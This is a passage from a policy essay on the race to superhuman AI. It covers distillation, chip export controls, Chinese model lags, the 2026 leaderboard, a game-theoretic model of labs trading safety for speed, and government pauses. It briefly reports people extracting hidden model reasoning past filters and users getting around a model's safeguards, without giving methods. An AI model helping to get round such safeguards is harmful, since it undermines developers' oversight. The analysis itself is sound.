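Distillation transfers some skills better than others. R1 scored 97% on a set of mathematics problems and 72% on a set of graduate-level science questions. A slightly smaller model trained on its outputs scored 94% and 62%, and a very small one scored 84% and 34%. Epoch also looked at Olmo 3, an open model that beat the best open models of its size while training on a sixth as much text. Its developers also used other methods, so distillation accounts for at most a sixfold saving. Epoch concludes that distillation probably reduces the compute needed several-fold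 but not tenfold, and that developers with a tenth of the compute probably can't compete at the frontier. It does not rule out a large algorithmic breakthrough that could change this.

The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, estimates that leading American developers have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad, and that this should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months, according to ChinaTalk. Distillation shortens that lead by about 6.5 months. Since 16 is four doublings, each doubling of the compute gap adds a little over three months to the lead if all four count equally. Distillation is then worth two doublings, or a fourfold saving in compute. That fits Epoch's estimate, but the two estimates are not independent because both draw on experiments with R1.

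Some people who follow Chinese AI closely think such estimates are too high. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) accepts that outputs from a frontier model give a new reasoning model a good start, but argues that they are not the main driver of Chinese progress. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* examines how three Chinese developers used Claude, according to Anthropic, and concludes that the benefit was very mixed. Moonshot attributes the gains in its Kimi K3 model to a new architecture and denies that they came from distillation.

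The leading companies are now trying to cut distillers off, which is close to a test of these claims. Anthropic and OpenAI hide their models' full reasoning and use automated filters to spot attempts to extract it. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic's early evidence suggests that distillers now get 90–99% less data, and OpenAI's testers can recover hidden reasoning less than 1% of the time, down from 54%. Coding is harder to protect because when a model edits files and runs tests on a customer's computer, the customer sees every action and can check whether the code works. A distiller can therefore learn from the results without seeing the reasoning. Coding is also the skill that contributes most to automating AI research. A grey market in China resells access to Claude through foreign accounts, and some resellers sell their customers' conversations as training data.

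### Who has the chips

Differences in compute among the leading American developers are much smaller than the gap between them and Chinese companies. Epoch AI gives tentative figures for the end of 2025, when between 12 and 16 million H100-equivalents were probably in operation worldwide:

| Developer | Compute at the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | about 1.7 million |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more |
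| xAI | 600,000 to 700,000 |
| Google DeepMind | probably just under half of Google's roughly 4 million |
| Meta's AI lab | uncertain, probably less than OpenAI |

Together these five probably had less than half the world's operating AI compute. The rest ran recommendation systems, image generators, smaller developers' models and much else.

The order in this table is a poor guide to whose model is best. Anthropic had about 70% as much data-centre power as OpenAI, yet it has often had the stronger model since. By the Institute for Progress's figures, a difference of that size would give a lead of less than two months. A better training run can easily outweigh that, though a tenfold gap is harder to overcome.

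Much of the world's AI compute is outside the leading developers' control, so its owners could quickly shift the balance among those developers. Google could give DeepMind chips that now serve its cloud customers. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent Anthropic an entire data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents of compute, which may have been almost a third of what Anthropic had a few months earlier. This spare capacity may not last. If OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadrupled their stock each year while the world's stock tripled, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five. By then a developer could grow quickly only if chipmakers produced more or sold less to somebody else, so their choice of customers would strongly affect which developers grew.

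### How export controls work

Export controls are government rules that limit who may buy or use advanced AI chips. They are the clearest attempt to influence which country's developers build superhuman AI first, because they restrict some developers and not others. The main ones come from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which since October 2022 has restricted China's ability to buy or make advanced chips.

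A rule of this kind has to define which chips count as advanced, and sellers then design chips that fall just below the limit. Nvidia did this with the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market that moved data between chips more slowly. BIS took about a year to respond. Its October 2023 rules replaced the limit on data transfer speed between chips with one on performance density, which caught the H800, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. The rules also extended licensing to dozens of other countries to stop firms there from passing chips on to China. In December 2024 BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory, which advanced AI chips need, and on more chipmaking equipment, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024).

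Chinese companies could still rent computing time on AI chips they could no longer buy. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips. Data-centre operators there bought Nvidia's chips lawfully and sold computing time to customers in China. The 2023 rules banned exports to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but left unclear whether this covered computing time.

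A BIS rule on remote access to computing power took effect on 19 November 2026. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give a Chinese company more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 750 H100s. This measure combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. Data centres that share work count as one. Chips already installed abroad can also come under the rule if their owner starts renting them to Chinese companies. Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too, with some exceptions.

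The limit is very low for frontier work, since OpenAI had more than 2,000 times as much computing power, measured in H100 equivalents, at the end of 2025. A Chinese company might rent just under the limit at each of several unconnected data centres, which could be enough for small experiments but not for a large training run in which all the chips have to work together. Enforcement depends on whether suppliers and data centres find out who their customers really are. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that a buyer's refusal to provide this information is a warning sign that the supplier has to resolve.

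The rule may also face a legal challenge. BIS used to advise that renting out computing capacity fell outside its export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had supported a bill to give it power over such rentals, apparently because it believed it needed a change in the law. BIS now maintains that the 2023 rules had banned them all along.

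### What the new rule has done to Moonshot

Moonshot AI, which makes China's strongest models, is especially exposed because it rents its training compute and prefers overseas providers. People familiar with the company told Reuters that Moonshot expects the interval between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas compute, and that capacity inside China could not make up the shortfall (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times). Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. At that pace K4 would follow around January 2027, but one of the sources thought it could slip to the middle of that year.

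Anonymous sources made these forecasts within days of the rule taking effect, and the forecasts assume the worst case. Operators that already served Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, and BIS will decide each case separately, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Moonshot is also looking for compute in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Still, the forecasts suggest that rented American chips supplied much of these developers' compute. On the Institute for Progress's figures, losing three-quarters of its compute would delay a developer by roughly six months.

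Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, has also fallen behind on its GLM-5.5 model, which it had planned to release in November. One source blamed the delay partly on the new safeguards against distillation, and the chip rule could delay the release further, to the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot has reportedly switched to distilling models from Google and Meta because Anthropic's and OpenAI's have become harder to use. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the safeguards slow updates to existing models first, because distilled data is used in post-training, while the chip rule will have more effect on the large pre-training runs behind new flagship models.

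The rule may change the ranking of Chinese AI companies before it affects the ranking of countries. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas data centres, while Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to run their models on its Ascend chips. DeepSeek could therefore overtake Moonshot without improving any faster than before. A control that slows China mostly preserves the United States' existing lead. Showing that it changed which country came first would require knowing that China would otherwise have overtaken the United States.

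### How far behind the followers are

Since 2023, every model at the top of Epoch AI's capability index has been American. Epoch found that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Many of the Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them.

The newest estimate, from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), is lower. It counts the days since a publicly available proprietary model first matched an open-weight model's score on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December because Moonshot had released nothing better. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

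Tests of particular skills tend to show longer lags. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, matched closed models from six to seven months earlier at hacking and other cybersecurity work. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that open models trailed by four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind overall in an April 2026 test, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

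A strong release can make the gap between Chinese and US AI look closed. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis's index in July 2026, and Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute published a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that K3 had dropped to ninth by mid-September. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), based on a joint test, found it significantly below the latest frontier models at cyber tasks. Zvi Mowshowitz guessed in *On Kimi K3* that it was about six months behind overall, with its post-training closer to the frontier than its pre-training. One would expect that pattern from a developer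 that can distil other models but is short of chips.

All these figures count the months since the leader was where the follower is now. The time the follower will need to reach the leader's current level matters more for who arrives first, and the two are equal only if the follower repeats the leader's progress at the same pace. If Moonshot's next model takes a year instead of six months, today's figure does not reflect the delay, but the measured lag will grow until the model appears. The figures also use public release dates. American companies often use their best models internally before selling them, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly, so ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American lead.

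### Whether controls fail or backfire

Four years of controls have not widened the American lead much, but this isn't good evidence that controls are ineffective, because they had many loopholes during those years. Chinese companies had stockpiles of chips, rented more abroad and distilled American models. The US government and the leading developers did not seriously restrict the renting or the distillation until the autumn of 2026. The fact that the lead has lasted isn't good evidence that the controls work either, since American developers were already ahead when the controls began.

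Smuggling is the most obvious way around the rules. In mid-2025 Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* reported that banned chips worth $1 billion had entered China since April. At about $30,000 each, $1 billion would buy some 33,000 H100s, or 2% of what OpenAI had at the end of the year. Smuggling on this scale can't close a sixteenfold gap between countries, but it could make a significant difference to one company. Singh's *Why Moonshot AI's launch has put Chinese startups in US crosshairs* reports that the White House has accused Moonshot of obtaining servers with Nvidia's newer GB300 chips and of using more compute in Thailand. BIS is investigating whether Chinese companies got restricted chips through unofficial channels.

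A second criticism of the controls is that scarcity made Chinese engineers more inventive. DeepSeek's models of early 2025 rivalled American ones with far fewer chips, and many people concluded that the controls had backfired. Swanson and Tobin give a different explanation in *Did US tech control failure spur China's AI leap?* DeepSeek said it had trained its model on H800s, which it could have bought legally before BIS banned them, and it had at least 10,000 of Nvidia's older A100s by 2021. Jimmy Goodrich, an adviser to RAND, told them DeepSeek would have struggled more if the government had restricted the H800 sooner. Scarcity may still have encouraged efficient methods, but DeepSeek published them, so developers with more chips could use them too. In that case, the controls may have brought superhuman AI closer for everyone without helping China reach it first.

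Chip scarcity may also have affected how Chinese companies release their systems. When Moonshot launched Kimi K2 in 2025, it had too few chips to serve its users quickly, and it acknowledged their complaints that the model was slow. Mint suggests that Chinese developers publish their weights partly because companies with more chips can then run the models for them. If a Chinese developer built the first superhuman system and published its weights, anyone with enough hardware could run it, and the developer could not recall it.

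Restrictions on distillation could also help the companies they are meant to slow. Zhang Yiming, ByteDance's founder, has forbidden its AI division to distil other companies' models. According to a Chinese news report paraphrased in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he thinks distillation can keep narrowing the gap but will hardly ever let a company move ahead. If he is right, American companies that block distillation are slowing their rivals now but pushing them towards the original research they would need to do to take the lead, though those rivals would still need chips for the experiments.

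China's own chips are the most serious long-term threat to the controls. Huawei's best chips match Nvidia's in some respects, but Huawei makes far fewer of them. Triolo expects it to become clear in 2027 whether Huawei's chips can sustain long training runs at close to the performance of leading Western systems. Chan expects the gap between American and Chinese models to widen in the near term, while Chinese developers gradually become less vulnerable to foreign restrictions. Epoch wrote in April 2026 that the gap was unlikely to narrow much within two to three years but that the longer run was harder to predict. The controls are therefore most likely to favour American developers if the first system becomes superhuman before about 2029. If that takes until the late 2030s, China may by then have a large chip industry of its own, partly because the United States refused to sell it chips.

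## Investment and competition between companies

Governments can keep chips from a rival country, but among American developers, chips mostly go to whoever can pay for them. Investors, customers and suppliers therefore influence which developers can compete for the lead. It is less clear that they can determine which one wins, because the lead changed repeatedly in 2026 among companies that all had plenty of money.

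### How money buys a place at the frontier

Developing a leading model costs billions of dollars, which pay for chips and researchers. According to Second Thoughts, only five companies had been able to spend that much by the spring of 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. A good model brings in revenue that helps buy more chips, and it attracts investors and talented people. Second Thoughts attributes the success of OpenAI and Anthropic to this ordinary business feedback, which operated before AI contributed much to research.

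Money does not guarantee a good model. Meta spent heavily but kept changing its AI leadership, and by that spring it had never produced a leading general-purpose model. xAI's disappointing results left it with too little use for one of its data centres, so it rented the whole site to Anthropic, giving a rival more compute.

A high rank doesn't guarantee revenue either. In February, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro led Artificial Analysis's general index and cost less than half as much to run as its rivals, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. In an informal survey that Second Thoughts cited a few months later, fewer than 1% of respondents preferred Gemini as a coding tool. The respondents may have leaned towards Anthropic, but several of Google DeepMind's own engineers reportedly threatened to leave if they had to give up Anthropic's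 Claude. A general index measures only roughly how well a product does the work customers pay for.

When chips are scarce, contracts from earlier years can matter more than cash. In early 2026, even the rental price of four-year-old H100 chips was rising, and Anthropic had more demand than it could serve. Its service often failed, and its attempts to free up capacity accidentally made its coding agent worse at least three times, once for more than a month. OpenAI had signed large data-centre deals before the shortage, and by one estimate it had reserved twice as much future capacity as Anthropic. A newcomer with the same amount of money could not have bought that capacity.

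Suppliers can also choose whom to back. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left the company to found a start-up called Discovery Loop with several other leading researchers. Google provides the start-up with money and computing power, and the venture capital firms Khosla Ventures and Radical Ventures led its funding, according to Axios. Google is thus supporting a possible competitor, and Google DeepMind can't use any chips that go to Discovery Loop.

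Cloud companies often have a reason to support several developers at once. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all sold access to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 takes the top spot on Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, so Google earned money from a model that competed with its own. Such a supplier may care more about keeping its data centres in use than about which developer wins, but in a shortage it still has to decide which developers must wait for computing capacity.

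### Changes of first place in 2026

When Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed Gemini 4 Carbon in November, PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that the frontier had "changed hands again". At least eight models led Artificial Analysis's general index during the year:

| Date in 2026 | Leading model | Score and nearest rivals | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
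| January | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | about 50, with Anthropic and Google close behind | The Decoder |
| Early February | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 53, about two points ahead of GPT-5.2 | The Decoder |
| 19 February | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 57, four points ahead of Opus 4.6 | Artificial Analysis |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 65, almost five points ahead of GPT-5.5 | Artificial Analysis |
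| July | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 61, two points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol | The Decoder |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 58 when Carbon overtook it | Artificial Analysis |
| Late October | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 59, two points ahead of GPT-6 Astra | Tom's Hardware |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 65, with GPT-6.2 Astra second and Gemini 4 Neon third at 61 | PYMNTS, Google |

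The scores come from several versions of the index, so they can't be compared across the whole year. Fable 5's score fell from 65 to 60 within a week when Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its tests in June. By then Fable 5 was temporarily unavailable, so the best model customers could use was Opus 4.8, which scored four points lower. Fable 5.1 scored 66 on 1 September, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), but 49 in late October on a newer version of the index.

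First place passed from one company to another at least five times between January and November. Google's position changed most. In early September its best model ranked tenth, behind a model Meta had just released, and its flagship Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed a June release date, according to Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026). Eight weeks later Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first, nine points ahead of Meta's best model, but it held first place for about three weeks at most.

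Few people would have predicted this. Second Thoughts had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to keep overtaking each other while everyone else found it very hard to catch up. But it warned against dismissing Google, which had enormous profits and almost as many AI chips as Microsoft and Amazon combined. A start-up with a late flagship and a tenth-placed model might have had trouble raising money for another attempt, whereas Google could pay for one itself. Fortune reported that Google had shifted researchers and compute to coding, but outsiders can't easily tell how much this contributed to Carbon.

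OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were the top three companies in both January and November. Chinese developers sometimes came close. Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example, was within four points of first place in July. Money seems to explain which companies are in the leading group much better than it explains which one leads in a given month.

Close competition between companies makes it easy to change the winner by accident but difficult to choose one. Suppose that two companies alternate in releasing a new best model each month, and that each of the next ten releases is equally likely to be the first superhuman one. A regulator who delays one of these releases by five weeks has a one-in-ten chance of changing the winner, because the delay matters only if that model would have been the first superhuman one. If the regulator instead delays every release from one company by five weeks, the other company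 wins in all ten cases rather than five.

Real releases are less regular, so even a lasting handicap would only shift the odds, though one of a few weeks could shift them a great deal when rivals are this close. An investor who provides slightly more compute every year is therefore more likely to change the order in the intended way than one who pays for a single large training run. The public ranking also leaves out unreleased models. If they were counted, the order of the companies may have changed less often than it did in the ranking.

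### How financial markets could change the order

Investors can unintentionally put some AI companies at a lasting disadvantage. If they become less willing to fund AI, Google and Meta can still use the profits from their older businesses, while OpenAI and Anthropic have to raise money on worse terms. A company worth $1 trillion can raise $20 billion by selling about 2% of itself. If its value halves, it has to sell about 4% to raise the same amount, and its existing owners may prefer to build a smaller data centre than give up that much.

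Second Thoughts argued that slower revenue growth could break the feedback that keeps OpenAI and Anthropic ahead, though it considered this unlikely. OpenAI's large early reservations of computing capacity help while chips are scarce, but they would then become a burden, because a company must pay for the capacity it has contracted even if its customers spend less than expected. If it couldn't pay, the data-centre owner could offer the capacity to a rival. The rival might then move ahead even if the quality of neither company's research had changed.

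Rank also affects how much money a company can raise. The Hindustan Times described Fable 5.2's results as the momentum Anthropic wanted before its stock-market debut, expected later that month. A good result just before a share sale may bring in more money than the same result just after it, and the company can spend that money on chips for years. The timing of a release could therefore have effects that outlast the model's few weeks in first place. The evidence for this is thin, however, because investors also consider revenue, contracts and many other factors.

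### Start-ups that rely on self-improvement

According to the small-team argument, a few people with the right idea could build superhuman AI before any rich company does. Some investors are now funding attempts to do this. Recursive Superintelligence, led by the AI researcher Richard Socher, has raised hundreds of millions of dollars to develop AI that improves itself, according to Axios. Discovery Loop wants to automate machine-learning research and then other sciences, and plans to use its system first on its own AI designs.

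These sums are large for new companies but small for frontier AI. A one-gigawatt data-centre campus costs about $45 billion, including its chips, and takes one to two years to build. A few hundred million dollars is around 1% of that cost. Neither start-up has a model near the top of Artificial Analysis's index.

Suppose a start-up with 1% of the leader's compute discovers a training method that is ten times as efficient. Its best model would be about as good as one the leader could train with the old method on a tenth of its compute. The start-up would need a hundredfold improvement to catch up. If the leader learned the new method, it would regain its hundredfold advantage.

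If a start-up found a new approach, the leading company would probably learn it before the start-up could build a giant data centre, just as rivals copied OpenAI's first reasoning model within months. Large companies can also hire the people behind new ideas. Lilian Weng, for example, left Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up she co-founded, to lead work on self-improvement at OpenAI. According to Second Thoughts, the leaders are at least as likely to absorb a start-up's new approach as the start-up is to overtake them.

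The best reason to doubt this conclusion is self-improvement. If a start-up's method sped up research enough, the start-up might cross the threshold before anyone copied it. By Gan's square-root rule, a developer with 1% of the leader's chips works a tenth as fast. Its method would have to speed up research tenfold just to match the leader's pace, and by more to make up for a late start. That is a lot to require, but Yudkowsky argued that the right insight would be worth far more than a tenfold speedup.

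A start-up can also get compute from a larger company, as Discovery Loop has from Google. If Discovery Loop then built the first superhuman system, this would show that a new idea can change which company gets there first, but not that an idea can win without scale. It would also show how much depends on the supplier, since Google could have given the same chips to another team.

Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Mini is a small example of a new design that makes better use of limited resources. Released in November, it is a "looped" transformer, which passes information through some of the same layers more than once. It scored 20 on Artificial Analysis's index, and no model that uses as few parameters at a time scored higher. The model is deliberately small, so scoring 45 points below Fable 5.2 doesn't mean that the design is bad. Thinking Machines published the weights, and a larger company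 could use the design to train a much bigger version.

### When companies trade safety for speed

Competition can also affect what kind of system comes first, and Vinge expected it to favour less safe machines. *Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2016), models this pressure as a race in which several teams try to build the first powerful AI and each chooses how much speed to give up for safety.

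Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. If e is 0, a team values a rival's safe victory as much as its own, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

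First suppose that every team knows all the capabilities, and that the leader is ahead of the next team by Δ. The leader can choose a safety level up to Δ higher than the follower's and still win. But if the follower's level is f, the follower could reduce it very slightly and win instead. That victory would be worth about f to the follower, whereas a safe win by the leader is worth (1 − e)(f + Δ) on average. The follower has no reason to cut its safety level only if

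f ≤ Δ(1 − e)/e.

Adding Δ to this limit gives the highest safety level the leader can choose without losing the race, which is Δ/e, capped at 1. With a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity (e = 1), that level is only 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. If e falls to 0.4, the chance of disaster falls to 50%. If e is 0.2, the leader can be completely safe.

More teams usually mean a smaller lead. When μ is 1, the best team's average lead over the second best is 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of teams. This is a third for two teams and a sixth for five.

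Now suppose that no team knows any capability, including its own. Every team then chooses the same safety level. If one team lowers its level by a small amount d, its chance of winning rises by about d/μ, and each extra victory is worth es more to it than a rival's. The cost is that its own victories, which happen with probability 1/n, become less safe by d. The gain and the cost are equal when

s = μ/(ne),

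again with a maximum of 1. With μ set to 1, the model gives these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | Enmity (e) | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0.5 | 0% | 60% |
| No capabilities | 1 | 50% | 80% |
| All capabilities | 0.5 | 42% | 67% |
| All capabilities | 1 | 67% | 83% |

More teams and more enmity between them both raise the danger. Information about rivals' progress can also raise it. If a team knows exactly how far behind it is, it also knows how much safety it must give up to win. Without that knowledge, a team is less tempted to make a small cut in safety, because the cut improves its odds only a little. Public rankings may therefore make a race more dangerous by letting companies see how close their rivals are.

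Investors could reduce enmity by owning shares in several competitors. A fund with equal stakes in two developers loses little if one beats the other safely, so its enmity, e, is close to 0. But managers make the safety decisions and may care much more than the fund about who wins, so shared ownership helps only if investors can influence those decisions.

The model is too simple for its percentages to be forecasts. Each team chooses its safety level once, whereas real companies can respond to one another for years. The model also assumes that each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit, but some safety work makes a product more useful, and customers may avoid a company whose system has caused harm. The model has no regulators, and its teams cannot promise to be careful in exchange for similar promises from the others. Any of these differences could make a real race safer. However, every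 team in the model understands the danger correctly, and a company that underestimates it would cut safety further.

Some recent behaviour looks more cautious than the model would predict. Google gave Gemini 4 Carbon to cybersecurity defenders before other customers, although its lead over the nearest rival was only one point. Google also worked with the US government on testing before release. OpenAI limited GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers. But these companies delayed sales rather than research, which cost them some revenue but hardly slowed their progress towards the threshold. Safety measures that interrupt training would be a better test of the model.

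*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) predicts that a race between states would put similar pressure on safety practices and the rules that govern them. If so, governments may be least willing to enforce safety rules when companies have the strongest reasons to ignore them.

### How openness makes a race closer

Publishing research helps followers more than leaders, because leaders already know what they publish. Bostrom argues in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that if all developers have the same algorithms or source code, they will differ mainly in computing power and data. More of them will then be near the frontier, and the leader will have less time to spare for safety.

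Bostrom gives the example of a method for controlling an AI that takes another six months to finish after the rest of the system works. A developer with a year's lead can finish this work and still be first, but one with a month's lead has to choose between finishing it and staying ahead. Safety can also make a system less effective. If a safe version runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, a developer can use the safe one without being overtaken only while it has a large lead or an agreement with its rivals.

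Having more competitors makes it more likely that at least one will be willing to go ahead without adequate safeguards, even if most are careful. Suppose each developer near the frontier has an independent 10% chance of being willing to do so. With three developers, the chance that at least one is willing is 27%. With ten, it is 65%. Competition can therefore favour a dangerous system even if it doesn't make any individual company less careful.

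Whether openness favours large or small developers depends on what is scarce. If computing power is the main constraint, shared algorithms favour rich companies and governments, because they can buy the most chips. If chips are plentiful and only one final idea is missing, openness helps small groups. Under complete secrecy, a developer has to make every discovery itself, which gives large groups an advantage more than proportional to their size. Bostrom suggests that when everyone can build on the same published work, a group's chance of adding the last idea may grow only in proportion to its size. Chips are scarce in 2026, so publication probably helps companies with large data centres more than it helps a developer working alone.

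When Bostrom wrote in 2017, the leading developers published much of their research. He thought competition for staff was one reason, since researchers like to build a reputation through papers and talks. Second Thoughts reports that leading American developers now rarely describe their advances. Their secrecy may lengthen their lead over Chinese followers, but it does less to keep OpenAI, Anthropic or Google ahead of the other two, because the three companies hire one another's staff.

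A company can share its safety methods without publishing everything it knows about making AI more capable. Bostrom favours openness about safety and about developers' goals and plans, so that outsiders can contribute to safety work and supervise development. If one company finds a cheap way to make its systems safer and publishes it, its rivals can adopt the method without falling behind. This might make the first superhuman system safer, whichever company builds it.

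## Oversight by governments and by the companies themselves

A company loses little by publishing a safety method, but it may fall behind its competitors if it stops training to fix a problem. OpenAI stopped some of its most important training twice in 2026, and the US government restricted new models from two American developers. Such stoppages and restrictions can change which company reaches superhuman AI first, but only if they slow one developer more than another.

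### Who can act, and how fast

A developer can watch its own models in training, and no outsider can match its information or speed. In August OpenAI told its staff to pause any suspicious activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that an alert was false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It has since built a central system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. But a company that halts its own work does not slow down other developers.

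A government can also delay a single developer quickly if it already has the legal power. In June the US Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models within days of their release. It acted on a report that users could get around one model's safeguards, so its speed depended on somebody noticing the problem and passing it on.

Delaying every developer equally requires a law or an agreement, and both are slow. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a 269-page draft law on AI on 4 June. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that no part of it had reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow". Legislators also need a measure that works for every company, such as spending, computing power or test scores. Even then, the same rule may hurt some companies more than others. *Behind the Curtain* (Axios,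 2026) points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams for a complicated certification process, while start-ups don't.

Blocking systems that fail a test delays only their developers, so it favours developers with safer systems, provided that the tests work. The tester could be a company's own safety team, an independent evaluator or a government agency. The heads of the three leading American developers all want outside testing but disagree about who should make the final decision. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a federal agency with the power to block releases from the start. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers an industry-funded body under federal supervision, with reviews that are voluntary at first. Sam Altman of OpenAI proposes an international forum led by the United States.

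Officials can favour a developer by buying its products or approving its models sooner, and penalise it by restricting its customers. They can do this in days, for reasons that have nothing to do with safety. A contract would have to be very large to change which developer comes first through money alone, since $450 million covers about 1% of the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre. An early approval might matter more when rivals are only weeks apart.

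Finally, an overseer can set conditions that the first superhuman system must meet, whoever builds it. OpenAI, for example, now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and a regulator could require the same of every developer. If the condition delays them all by about the same amount of time, it changes what kind of system comes first but not who builds it. But the regulator has to know which conditions make a system safer and write them before anyone builds a superhuman one.

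### When a delay hands first place to a rival

The main objection to oversight is that whoever escapes it will reach superhuman AI first. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' situation to a game in which both players would gain from restraint, but each does better by defecting whatever the other does. In its 2025 safety rules, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, as long as overall risk did not increase (The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*). The investor David Sacks, who used to lead AI policy at the White House, raised the same objection about countries in July. When China's Kimi K3 came close to the best American models, he warned that the United States could lose its lead through too much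 bureaucracy (Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ παίρνει στα χέρια του την «πύλη» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*).

Whether the objection holds depends on the length of the delay, the size of the lead and the rules that rivals face. Suppose that a regulator stops the leader's research for two months:

| | Leader one month ahead | Leader six months ahead |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | Leader first by one month | Leader first by six months |
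| Only the leader stops | Follower first by one month | Leader first by four months |
| Only the leader stops, and the follower works at half speed meanwhile | Tie | Leader first by five months |
| Both stop | Leader first by one month | Leader first by six months |

The third row describes a follower that gets half its progress from copying the leader and has nothing new to copy while the leader makes no progress. In practice, the follower would run out of things to copy gradually, so the true result would probably lie between the second and third rows.

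A regulator would not know exactly how large the lead is. Suppose its estimate is right on average but has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of two months. A leader that seems to be one month ahead then has a 69% chance of finishing first, and stopping only the leader for two months reduces this to 31%. If the leader seems to be six months ahead, the same delay lowers its chance only from 99.9% to 98%.

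OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were within weeks of one another for most of 2026, so if the US government stopped one of them for two months, another American company would probably take its place. Stopping all three for two months would leave their order unchanged and might not help China much, because ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind. But on Raschka's lower estimate, Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the best public American models by only 64 days when it came out, so a two-month stop would erase almost the entire lead, not counting unreleased models. People who disagree about whether the United States could pause without losing its lead may be using different measures of the gap.

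The same delay matters more once AI does the research. In the earlier example, software became twice as good every eleven days after research was automated. At that rate, a leader one month ahead would have software about six times as good as its follower's. If the leader stopped for two months while the follower, also automated, kept working, the leader's software would end up only about a sixth as good as the follower's.

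All this assumes that the overseer stops research. A two-month ban on selling a model would slow the company's progress much less, because it could keep developing the next one.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

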